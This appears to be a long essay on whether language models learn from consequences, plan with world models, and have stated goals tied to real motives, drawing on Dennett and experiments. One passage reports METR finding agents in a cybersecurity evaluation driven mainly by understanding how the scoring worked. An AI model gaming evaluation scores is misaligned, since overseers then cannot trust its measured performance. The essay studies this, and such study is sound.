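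Reinforcement learning, at first a small addition to pretraining, soon became a large part of how language models are trained. In a review of 2025, quoted by hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy wrote that training on automatically checkable rewards had taken up computing power originally meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, but developers ran reinforcement learning for much longer, and he credited most of that year's progress in capability to the longer runs. The leading models are therefore no longer systems that only imitate text.

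This training has the basic features of animal conditioning. The model's behavior varies because it picks tokens partly at random. Something in its environment responds, and behavior that led to a good result becomes more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer for it to improve, just as nobody has to show a rat which food to avoid.

But a rat starts with reflexes and appetites, while a model starts reward training with a policy learned from text and can already write a plausible attempt at most tasks. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's outputs become less like those of an earlier version, usually the one from before reward training. This keeps the new behavior close to what the model learned by imitation.

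Another difference is that a Skinnerian creature's reinforcers are built in, while models get their rewards from raters or from programs that check answers. These rewards can still count even though somebody else chose them. A rat doesn't choose its reinforcers either, since they evolved, and Sutton told Patel that a reward function is arbitrary and might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. The distinction from the cake example is more useful. A program that runs a model's code and reports that the tests failed is reporting a consequence of what the model did, while a rater who likes the look of the code is only predicting one.

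A rat also keeps learning throughout its life, whereas developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it. If a user's project fails because of the model's advice, those parameters don't change unless the developer later trains on the conversation. Dennett's definition requires events to adjust a creature's design during its own life. A released model is more like an animal that was conditioned when young and now forgets at the end of each day what it learned that day.

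### Does reward add anything new?

Conditioning can make an animal do something more often, and it can also produce behavior the animal never showed before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the second effect in language models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In the mathematics tests, the "before" models were base models, which have only been pretrained.

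They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts succeeds. It measures how reliable the model is when k is 1, and shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. The training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but apparently stopped it from solving some that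 it had previously solved only rarely.

A model with hundreds of attempts might just guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in an elementary mathematics test. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. It also gave a high probability to solutions written by the reward-trained model, which suggests it could easily have written them, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

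They conclude that current reward training does not give models fundamentally new ways to reason. By contrast, distillation, in which a smaller model imitates the worked solutions of a stronger one, did let the smaller model solve problems it could not solve before. That fits the finding by Gandhi and colleagues that Llama needed examples of checking and backtracking before reward could strengthen those behaviors.

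This doesn't show that the Skinnerian level is missing. Under the law of effect, rewarded behavior becomes more frequent, and a rat that presses a lever more often for food has learned from reward even if it could always press levers. But the results do suggest that the models learned most of the behaviors that reward acted on from text.

It is less clear that this has to be so. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go through reward alone. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might give a different result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, in which developers control the order or difficulty of the problems. This could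 help because a model learns nothing from a puzzle it always fails, but practice on easier puzzles might improve it until it sometimes solves the hard one. Animal trainers similarly reward small steps toward a trick.

### Stating a strategy and following it

If models have mind tools without the level below, they might be able to explain a good strategy and then fail to use it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the closest direct test of this. The test used Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which had already had some post-training to follow instructions.

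The main task was a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The model chooses among 5, 10 or 20 colored buttons. Each gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It can see its earlier presses and the reward from each. If it always presses the button that has done best so far, it may never find a better one, but if it keeps trying new buttons, it wastes presses on bad ones.

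The models settled on a button too early. With 10 buttons, the two larger models tried about 65% of them on average and the smallest tried 40%, and they had mostly stopped trying new ones after 10 presses. When the researchers didn't let the models reason in writing first, all three tried only about 25%. The largest model tried almost 90% of the 10 options when the task used numbers instead of colored buttons.

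The smallest model also tended to copy. When the researchers gave it records in which one button appeared over and over, it chose that button 96% of the time, even if another had given a higher reward. The largest model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues think this habit is left over from imitating text. That is plausible, since a page that repeats the word "blue" fifty times will probably continue with "blue".

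They then tested whether the largest model could follow a strategy that it knew. They asked it to write out the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, a standard solution to the bandit problem, then do the calculations and act on them. A common version gives each button a value

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where r̄_i is the button's average payment so far, n_i is how many times the model has pressed it, and t is the number of presses overall. The second term is a bonus for buttons the model knows little about. An untried button has n_i = 0, so its value is infinite and the algorithm tries it before returning to any other.

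The model identified the highest-value button correctly in 87% of its calculations. But when its calculation was correct, it chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the algorithm's choice only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but on either figure the model usually didn't act on its own calculation. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

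In the printed example, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite values and that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest value, though it had already pressed green seven times, and pressed it again. The mistake was in the written reasoning before the model acted. Its last statement about what it would do was accurate, but its description of its strategy did not match its behavior. This matters for inferring a model's goals from its words, because one answer can contain both kinds of statement.

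The researchers then trained the two smaller models with rewards. Over 30,000 updates and hundreds of different sets of buttons, the models wrote their reasoning, pressed buttons and received the payments as rewards. After training, both earned closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the available buttons. It also copied repeated choices less, though it still copied them when there were many repetitions. The same method helped it at tic-tac-toe. When the researchers listed the legal moves, it went from losing nearly every game against a strong search program to drawing on average.

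The training didn't make the models explore as well as they should. An extra reward for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. Making the model try every button once worked even better. With that rule, the largest model came close to the UCB algorithm even without reward training, so it could choose well once it had the information.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the smallest model to imitate 32,000 runs of the UCB algorithm, and it performed about as well as the algorithm itself. So a model can learn this strategy without experiencing the consequences of its own choices, if it sees enough examples of the strategy in the same kind of task. Based on Sutton's argument, one would expect imitation to do worse.

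The gap is also questionable evidence that the Skinnerian level is missing. A simple Skinnerian creature repeats whatever brought it the most reward, and the largest model did much the same when it kept pressing the best button it had found. It was responding to rewards in the record but not using the UCB algorithm, a mind tool. Only the smallest model's copying looks like pure imitation.

The experiment is still good evidence that a model can have a mind tool and not act on it. It is weaker evidence that reward training helps. Schmied and colleagues say reward training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap directly in the largest model and report the effects of reward training only for the two smaller ones. All three models are small by current standards and had far less reward training than recent agents, so the 58% figure is not a good estimate for recent agents.

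### Base models, chat assistants and agents

Premise (2) is true of a text-only base model at this level, because its outputs during training did not affect the text it received next. It may adapt to feedback in its prompt, as Silver and Sutton's broad definition allows, but it learned to do so from text.

A chat assistant trained mainly on ratings reaches the Skinnerian level in a limited way. It learns from reward, because training adjusts its parameters according to how its answers are rated. But the reward is usually based on someone's opinion of the answer rather than on what happens when someone uses it. Such training can teach an assistant what raters approve of, and it will help users to the extent that the raters are right.

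The premise that language models don't learn from the consequences of their own actions is least true of agents trained with rewards. During training, such an agent edits a program, the tests pass or fail, and the result changes how it approaches the next program. The premise still partly holds, because the model had already learned language before this training and usually stops learning when the developer releases it.

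Reward training may also affect what an agent seems to be trying to do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scoring worked. Long training in which scores determined which behavior was reinforced might produce that interest. But it could also come from the human writing the models were trained on, which includes a great deal about people trying to work out what examiners want.

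## Do language models test actions in an internal model before acting?

A Popperian creature can test actions in an internal model before acting, so it can avoid some of the mistakes that an animal learning only from reward has to make before it can learn from them. Premise (2) includes the claim that language models can't do this, or can't do it well. Evidence from 2024 supports that claim much better than evidence from late 2026 does.

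### Looking two steps ahead

Researchers use the term "world model" for several things, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. The premise concerns a narrower sense of the term, an internal representation of the environment's hidden states and of how actions change them.

Suppose a squirrel on a tree trunk can take 3 nuts from a near branch or step onto a thin branch that leads to 10. It can't see whether the thin branch is sound (the hidden state), but judges from the look of the tree that the probability is 0.8. Stepping onto the branch brings no nuts, but lets the squirrel feel whether it is sound before running on or turning back. Running on gets it 10 nuts if the branch is sound and a bad fall if it is rotten. Turning back gets it nothing, because a jay will have taken the 3 nuts by then.

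The value of a first action a, looking two steps ahead, is

$$Q(a)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}u(s',a')$$

Here s is the present state, s′ is a state that a might lead to, and P̂ is the squirrel's estimate of how likely that is. The last part is the payoff u of the best second action a′ in that state, which is to run on if the branch is sound (10 nuts) and to turn back if it is rotten (0). The thin branch is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 3. After a storm, the squirrel might lower its estimate that the branch is sound to 0.2. The thin branch is then worth 2, so the squirrel takes the 3 nuts. A purely Skinnerian squirrel that had come to like thin branches would have to fall before it changed its choice.

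A language model could write out this calculation correctly, since textbooks are full of similar ones. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, might also track whether the branch is sound. But the model would be Popperian only if its choice depended on what it represented, so that changing "sound" to "rotten" inside the model changed what it did. The Gemma2 model worked out which button to press and then pressed another, so it did not use the plan it had written.

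### Othello boards and rhymes

The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on game records that listed only the squares played and never showed the board. They still trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's activations, to identify which squares held which discs. When they edited the activations as if a disc had changed color, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler probe worked if it classified discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

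The network therefore represented the board and used that representation to predict which moves were legal, not to find a good one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation of the current state, as in the Othello work, from a model that predicts what each action will lead to, and the squirrel's calculation needs both.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, reports something closer to planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models. The model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its activations represented the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green",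 it wrote a line that led up to "green".

The earlier words in the line depended on a word the model had not yet written. This is good evidence that the model can choose its next steps with a later one in mind, without writing a plan. However, the later step was another word in its own text. The model didn't have to predict how anything outside the poem would respond, so the experiment can't show how well it would handle the thin branch.

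### Good directions from a bad map

Other experiments tested whether networks that predict well have a coherent model of what they are predicting. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and compass directions, but no map. Almost every turn the networks proposed was possible, and one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

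But predicting possible turns doesn't require much of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Their stricter test used two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-route network scored 10%, and a network trained on random wandering scored 50%. The map the researchers reconstructed from the wandering network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors alone don't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked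 much more like Manhattan.

They also forced the networks to take detours, a bit like the storm in the squirrel example. When they replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, only 8% of the shortest-route network's journeys were valid. The wandering network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half the turns. Its map was flawed but evidently good enough for rerouting, probably because its training had covered many more odd situations. Similarly, an Othello network trained on synthetic games passed the stricter tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed both.

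These were small networks trained for one purpose, but Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different judgments about which further clues were possible, scoring only 21% for consistency.

A physics experiment showed even more clearly that a model can predict well without explaining well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The formulas that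 best fitted the network's answers made no physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and each of five samples of solar systems produced a different formula. When a comparison program was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, it recovered the correct law every time.

The same researchers had an Othello network reconstruct the board. The board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

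Transformers can avoid this failure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the orbit experiment had made the problem unnecessarily hard. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on continuing a long curve, and it developed representations of Newton's forces.

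So whether a transformer learns the underlying law depends partly on how its designers present the data and how much earlier data it can use. Language models process text as tokens and can use very long passages as context, which makes them more like the network that failed. But their training text included Newton's law in words, and neither physics experiment tested whether a network can use such a statement.

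### What a capable agent must contain

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities don't change. The agent observes the whole state and doesn't randomize its actions. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

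Anyone who can observe what such an agent chooses under different goals can then estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06 for an agent that can handle sequences of 101 subgoals. For an agent limited to two subgoals, the bound is about 0.6, which is useless.

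The proof works by offering the agent pairs of goals. Suppose a robot's jump across a gap succeeds 80% of the time. An experimenter asks it to make 100 jumps and to commit, with its first move, to either at most k successes or more than k. A competent robot commits to more than k when k is 60 and to at most k when k is 95. It switches when k is around 80, so the experimenter can work out the success rate from its choices without looking inside it.

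Language models don't clearly meet the theorem's conditions. They usually choose tokens partly at random, and they work with websites, files and people that they can't fully observe and that keep changing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these obstacles by extending the result to agents that randomize and to partly hidden environments, though the estimates are less accurate when the agent randomizes. The competence requirement is harder to meet. The shortest-route taxi network, for example, seemed expert until it had to handle a detour. Richens and colleagues did recover a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals, but the agent's world had only 20 states and five actions.

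They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model. They point out that their main theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. An agent that looked up the best action for every goal and situation in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem. The experimenter could extract the probabilities from the table, even though the agent never predicted the results of its actions. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect very capable agents to have world models, but a weaker reason to call them Popperian.

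### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games that test most of these abilities together. The player uses a few keys and clicks on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, and has to discover without instructions what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so tools inherited from text should help less than usual. Players score higher by taking fewer actions, and reasoning doesn't count as an action, so it helps to try moves in thought first.

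Human testers could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score by a frontier language model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. That spring, these scores were strong evidence that language models lacked the Popperian level, but newer models scored much higher. ARC Prize reported a score of about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

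The same page also lists a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. It is fairer to compare it with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness.

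The higher score is still informative, since animals also keep their train of thought between moves. It also suggests that some earlier failures were failures of memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Poor perception may also have contributed to the failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text to separate poor perception from poor reasoning, although some puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly.

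ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. One would expect both behaviors from a player that tests actions in a model of the game.

However, a score doesn't show how a system achieved it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top AI system in an earlier preview of the games was an image-processing network that learned by reinforcement. It scored 12.58%, far above the language models' scores on the released games in the spring, and it is the kind of system one would first think of as Skinnerian. Practice is another possible explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had trained models on puzzles like those in its two previous tests, deliberately or not, because Gemini 3 used the tests' number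 code for colors without being told it. A model that had practiced on thousands of similar games might have good habits for new ones and need little look-ahead. There is no evidence that practice explains Astra's score, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

Even so, a more defensible premise is that language models can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and act on what they find, but do so unevenly, and that nobody knows how much of this is look-ahead. The premise can no longer be that they are simply unable to do it.

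### Planning on the page

Astra's written rules suggest that the text a model produces before acting could make up for a missing inner environment, much as people plan on paper when a problem is too big to work out in their heads. Buckner makes a related proposal to use a language model as the inner speech of a larger system, with other parts that perceive, remember and act. He proposes this because he thinks pure language models lack, among other things, the imagination to explore possibilities they have never encountered and the control to keep a long plan on track.

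Tree of Thoughts is a method for making a language model explore several lines of reasoning. It was tested on the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the system might try 13 × 10 = 130, judge that 130, 4 and 9 can't make 24, and abandon that line. It might also try 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, and reach 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of these problems unaided and 74% when the system could keep five candidates open at each stage.

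This is a Popperian procedure, since the system discards bad options before committing to an answer. But arithmetic is an unusually easy case, because the system can calculate the consequences of each step on the page. Writing "the branch will hold" doesn't test the branch, so the prediction is only as good as the model's information about branches, as Dennett argued of inner environments in general.

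A larger system can get some of this information from its other parts. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, also among Buckner's examples, one program describes the scene in words, another reports whether each action succeeded, and a language model uses both reports to choose the next step. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift, the model sensibly proposed finding a lighter one, but only after the attempt had failed and the researchers had hinted at the reason. DeepMind's imagination-augmented agents are closer to the squirrel. To solve a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, they predicted the frames that different moves would produce and chose among the moves, without using language.

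A model may also plan while it writes without the plan appearing in the text. Buckner describes experiments in which transformers learned to produce rows of dots before answering, and then scored between 94% and 100% on problems they couldn't solve without the dots. The dots contained no readable reasoning, so the useful work must have happened in the network's internal computations. Astra may do something similar, since The Next Web reports that it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

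A model may therefore look ahead by writing a plan, or it may only produce the plan alongside its decision. Researchers could test this by changing a rule in Astra's notes mid-game. If Astra then played by the changed rule, the notes would be part of how it chooses its moves.

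## What ties people's stated goals to their motives, and do models lack it?

A thirsty toddler reaches for a cup of juice before she can ask for it. Her father says "You want juice?" as he hands it over, and after some weeks she says "want juice" herself. If she says it when she wants the ball, she gets juice instead. She learns to use the words correctly because misusing them doesn't get her what she wants, so her parents can usually rely on what she says she wants.

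According to premise (3), which generalizes from cases like this, the lower rungs tie what people say to what they pursue. The argument needs this premise because otherwise the rungs that models lack would have no bearing on whether to believe what models say. The premise would be wrong if people's statements were a poor guide to their behavior, or if something other than reward learning and planning made them a good one.

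### Words that attach to an older mind

In his 1994 lecture, Dennett compared words to parasites that invade a brain, and argued that they have to anchor themselves on "the hills and valleys" that evolution has already shaped there. He cited the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues, who had evidence that children have a genetic head start with a few very abstract concepts, such as ownership and being alive. When a child encounters the words for owning, giving, taking, keeping and hiding, the words "find homes already partially built for them". Dennett gave a similar account of words such as "beside" and "behind", which linguists had traced to representations of space that help to control movement.

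"Mine" fits this account well, since a two-year-old has been clutching toys long before she learns the word. Dennett didn't discuss "want" or "avoid", but the same reasoning applies to them. A Skinnerian creature's built-in reinforcers already make it seek some things and shun others. The toddler has already pulled her hand away from hot things when she learns "avoid", and the word names what she was doing.

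A language model can learn from text that people who call something "mine" tend to object when somebody takes it. But during pretraining the model has nothing that anyone could take. If Dennett was right about children, the model learns the word without the older structure it attaches to in a child.

That still falls short of premise (3). Anchoring helps explain how a child can mean something by "mine", but a child can mean it and still be wrong, as when she shouts it while holding another child's truck. Dennett also thought researchers were only beginning to work out how such structures interact with language when it arrives.

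### What a body adds

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) give a much more detailed version of the idea, drawn from neuroscience, in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They argue that people first learn how the world works by acting in it, and that language then builds on this knowledge. A child has handled and broken things before she hears the word "fragile". Robot developers often work in the opposite order, starting with a pretrained language model and adding vision and movement. Language models seem to reverse Dennett's levels in much the same way.

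Two of the examples Pezzulo and colleagues give bear directly on goals, and the first is how the brain regulates the body. The brain can't directly observe how much water or energy the body has left, so it infers this from internal signals. It also predicts what the body will need and prepares in advance, a process called allostasis. Its methods range from reflexes such as sweating to deliberate actions such as looking for shelter or buying an umbrella. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, the same system judges whether an outcome is good or bad for the organism. Living things therefore have needs and goals "from the outset", whereas developers typically add goals to an AI system later.

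This suggests how the tie in premise (3) could work. When a thirsty man says "I want some water" and then walks to the kitchen, the same bodily state causes both the sentence and the walk. This common cause makes the sentence good evidence of what he will do. A language model's statements and actions may have no such common cause.

The other example is how animals tell events they caused from events they didn't. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends its sensory systems a copy of the command, or a prediction of what the movement will feel or look like. The sensory systems can then discount the predicted effects. For instance, when people look from left to right, the image sweeps across the retina, but the room seems to stay still. When they press gently on the side of one eyeball, the room seems to move, because the brain has sent no ordinary eye-movement command that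 would predict the change.

Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may contribute to people's sense of being in control. If it is disturbed, people may fail to recognize their own part in an outcome or take credit for something they did not cause. Anyone who says "I was trying to open the window" needs some way to distinguish what they did from what just happened, since the window could also have blown open. A text-only model has little chance to learn this distinction in pretraining, when its outputs don't affect what it reads next. A coding agent has more chance, because it processes both its own text and the text returned by the computer that runs its code.

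It is unknown how much of this a system needs to have reliable goals. Pezzulo and colleagues say that researchers can't yet tell which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also think that passively trained systems might end up representing some things, such as space, in similar ways to systems that learn by acting.

Premise (3) has a further gap. The circuits they describe connect needs to actions, but the premise also requires a connection between needs and speech. A need can affect what someone does without appearing in his explanation, as when someone who has skipped lunch becomes irritable and sincerely blames a colleague.

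### Could other words do the anchoring?

Dennett himself later raised the possibility that words could anchor one another. In a 2017 book, he considered how much information Google Translate must have about the contexts of the word "knife". It would have found the word near "cut", "sharp", "wield", "whittle", "butter" and "pocket", each of which has neighbors of its own. He asked whether this might amount to a kind of grounding, perhaps even "the only sort of grounding most of us have for technical terms" such as "Higgs boson".

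A model could also learn from the words used near "want", such as "try", "ask", "get" and "disappointed", that people who want something usually try to get it and are unhappy if they fail. That may be enough to follow a novel. But unlike "Higgs boson", "I want" makes a claim about the speaker. A psychologist could write an excellent encyclopedia article on jealousy without noticing that he was jealous of his brother. Similarly, a model could know everything about how people use "want" and have no information about whether the word applies to itself.

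Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, goes further and argues that thinking doesn't require senses at all. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery, but can work out that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a being seems conceivable, and he argues that we should accept it as possible unless something rules it out. He considers several theories that might rule it out and finds that each succeeds only for some concepts. It is plausible, for example, that the concept of red is partly made of visual experience, but much less plausible that the concept of two is. He calls his case a brisk overview and not a decisive argument, and he does not claim that language models think.

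Chalmers thinks a pure thinker, one without senses, could understand some of the words people use to state goals. It could have the concepts "I" and "decide", but could only partly grasp "painful" or "walk". If it could also talk, it could borrow more concepts from other speakers, much as most people can talk about Barack Obama without having met him. So if language models can think at all, a text-only model that said "I want to avoid causing pain" might fully understand "I" and have a second-hand understanding of "pain". Chalmers also counts desiring as a kind of thinking, so a lack of senses would not by itself stop a system from wanting something, although he argues mainly about judgments.

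Chalmers's conclusion weakens premise (3) less than it might seem to, because he separates being able to think a thought from having good reason to believe it. A system without senses might be able to think "I want to be helpful", but that wouldn't make the thought true.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) count motivation as one of four parts of intelligence. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent values based on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. In their view, a system that only predicts text has no motivation because it has no reason to rank one state of the world above another. It needs a source of values, which doesn't have to be a body. They argue that survival is just one very difficult goal in a very complicated environment, and that a digital agent could have others. They imagine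 an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes, tracks which kind of work pays best, and asks a person for help with identity checks.

If this is right, "want" and "avoid" could refer to something in an agent trained by reward. A coding agent would avoid failing tests much as a rat avoids nausea. Ma and Narayanan give training on human ratings as an example of how a model can acquire such values. Silver and Sutton would probably not accept that example, since they don't regard ratings as grounded if the rater has never tried out the answer.

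But an agent that avoids failing tests might not use the word "avoid" for what it is doing. It learned the word from people writing about avoiding things like traffic and taxes, and being rewarded for passing tests may never have affected how it applies the word to itself. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent without a body can have values, but they don't argue that it can report them.

Wallis offers another possibility, that words can get their meaning from the activities in which people use them. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a bricklayer teaches a child to bring a slab when he calls "slab!" The child can do this by connecting the sound with a familiar activity, before knowing that the word refers to a kind of brick. Wallis thinks language models ground words in human practices in a similar way.

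Some statements of goals are conventional. A hotel receptionist who says "I'd love to help you with that" is opening a conversation in the usual way, and no guest takes it as a report of what she loves. If a model has learned the same practice, its use of the sentence is competent but gives almost no evidence of its operative goal. By contrast, when the receptionist tells her sister that she wants to quit, her sister has good reason to believe her. Premise (3) is about statements of this second kind.

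### How well people explain themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in their review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked why they did something, people give a cause that seems plausible, based on theories they already hold about why people do things. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

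In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

In another, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probable,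 but their reports were unreliable. For one answer, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced, and for another, no students reported one.

An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier makes it harder to blame forgetfulness. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds of this hint, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

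The best evidence that people are using general theories comes from comparing their explanations with outsiders' predictions. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a distressing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the description predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported. If people can give the same explanation without having had the experience, the explanation probably didn't come from observing one's own mind.

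This is a problem for a premise that contrasts people with models. Theories about why people do things are mind tools, and human writing is full of them. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a model that explains its behavior by producing what a person would plausibly say is doing roughly what people do. The people in these studies had working bodies and a lifetime of learning from consequences, but their explanations were still inaccurate.

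However, the studies are mostly about the causes of a choice, not its goal. The passersby were wrong about why they chose the pair on the right, but nobody doubts that they were trying to pick the best stockings. They would presumably have rejected a pair full of holes. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is therefore a strong reason to distrust people's answers to "Why did you do that?" but a much weaker reason to distrust their answers to "What are you trying to do?"

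Part of Nisbett and Wilson's review does concern motives. In an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, people took painful electric shocks during a learning task, then agreed to repeat it. Some had a good reason to continue, while others knew only that the experimenter was curious. The second group learned faster the next time and showed weaker physical reactions, as if the shocks had become less unpleasant, but they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson found two such studies that reported the correlation between what people said about their motives and how they behaved, and it was zero in both. They wrote to the other researchers, and the three who still had their data all reported correlations close to zero.

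Five correlations are not many, and these experiments created unusual motives by deceiving people. Nisbett and Wilson warned that such deception might mislead people in ways that ordinary life does not. They also admitted choosing situations for their own studies in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some people may have denied being influenced by the position of the stockings because the idea sounded silly.

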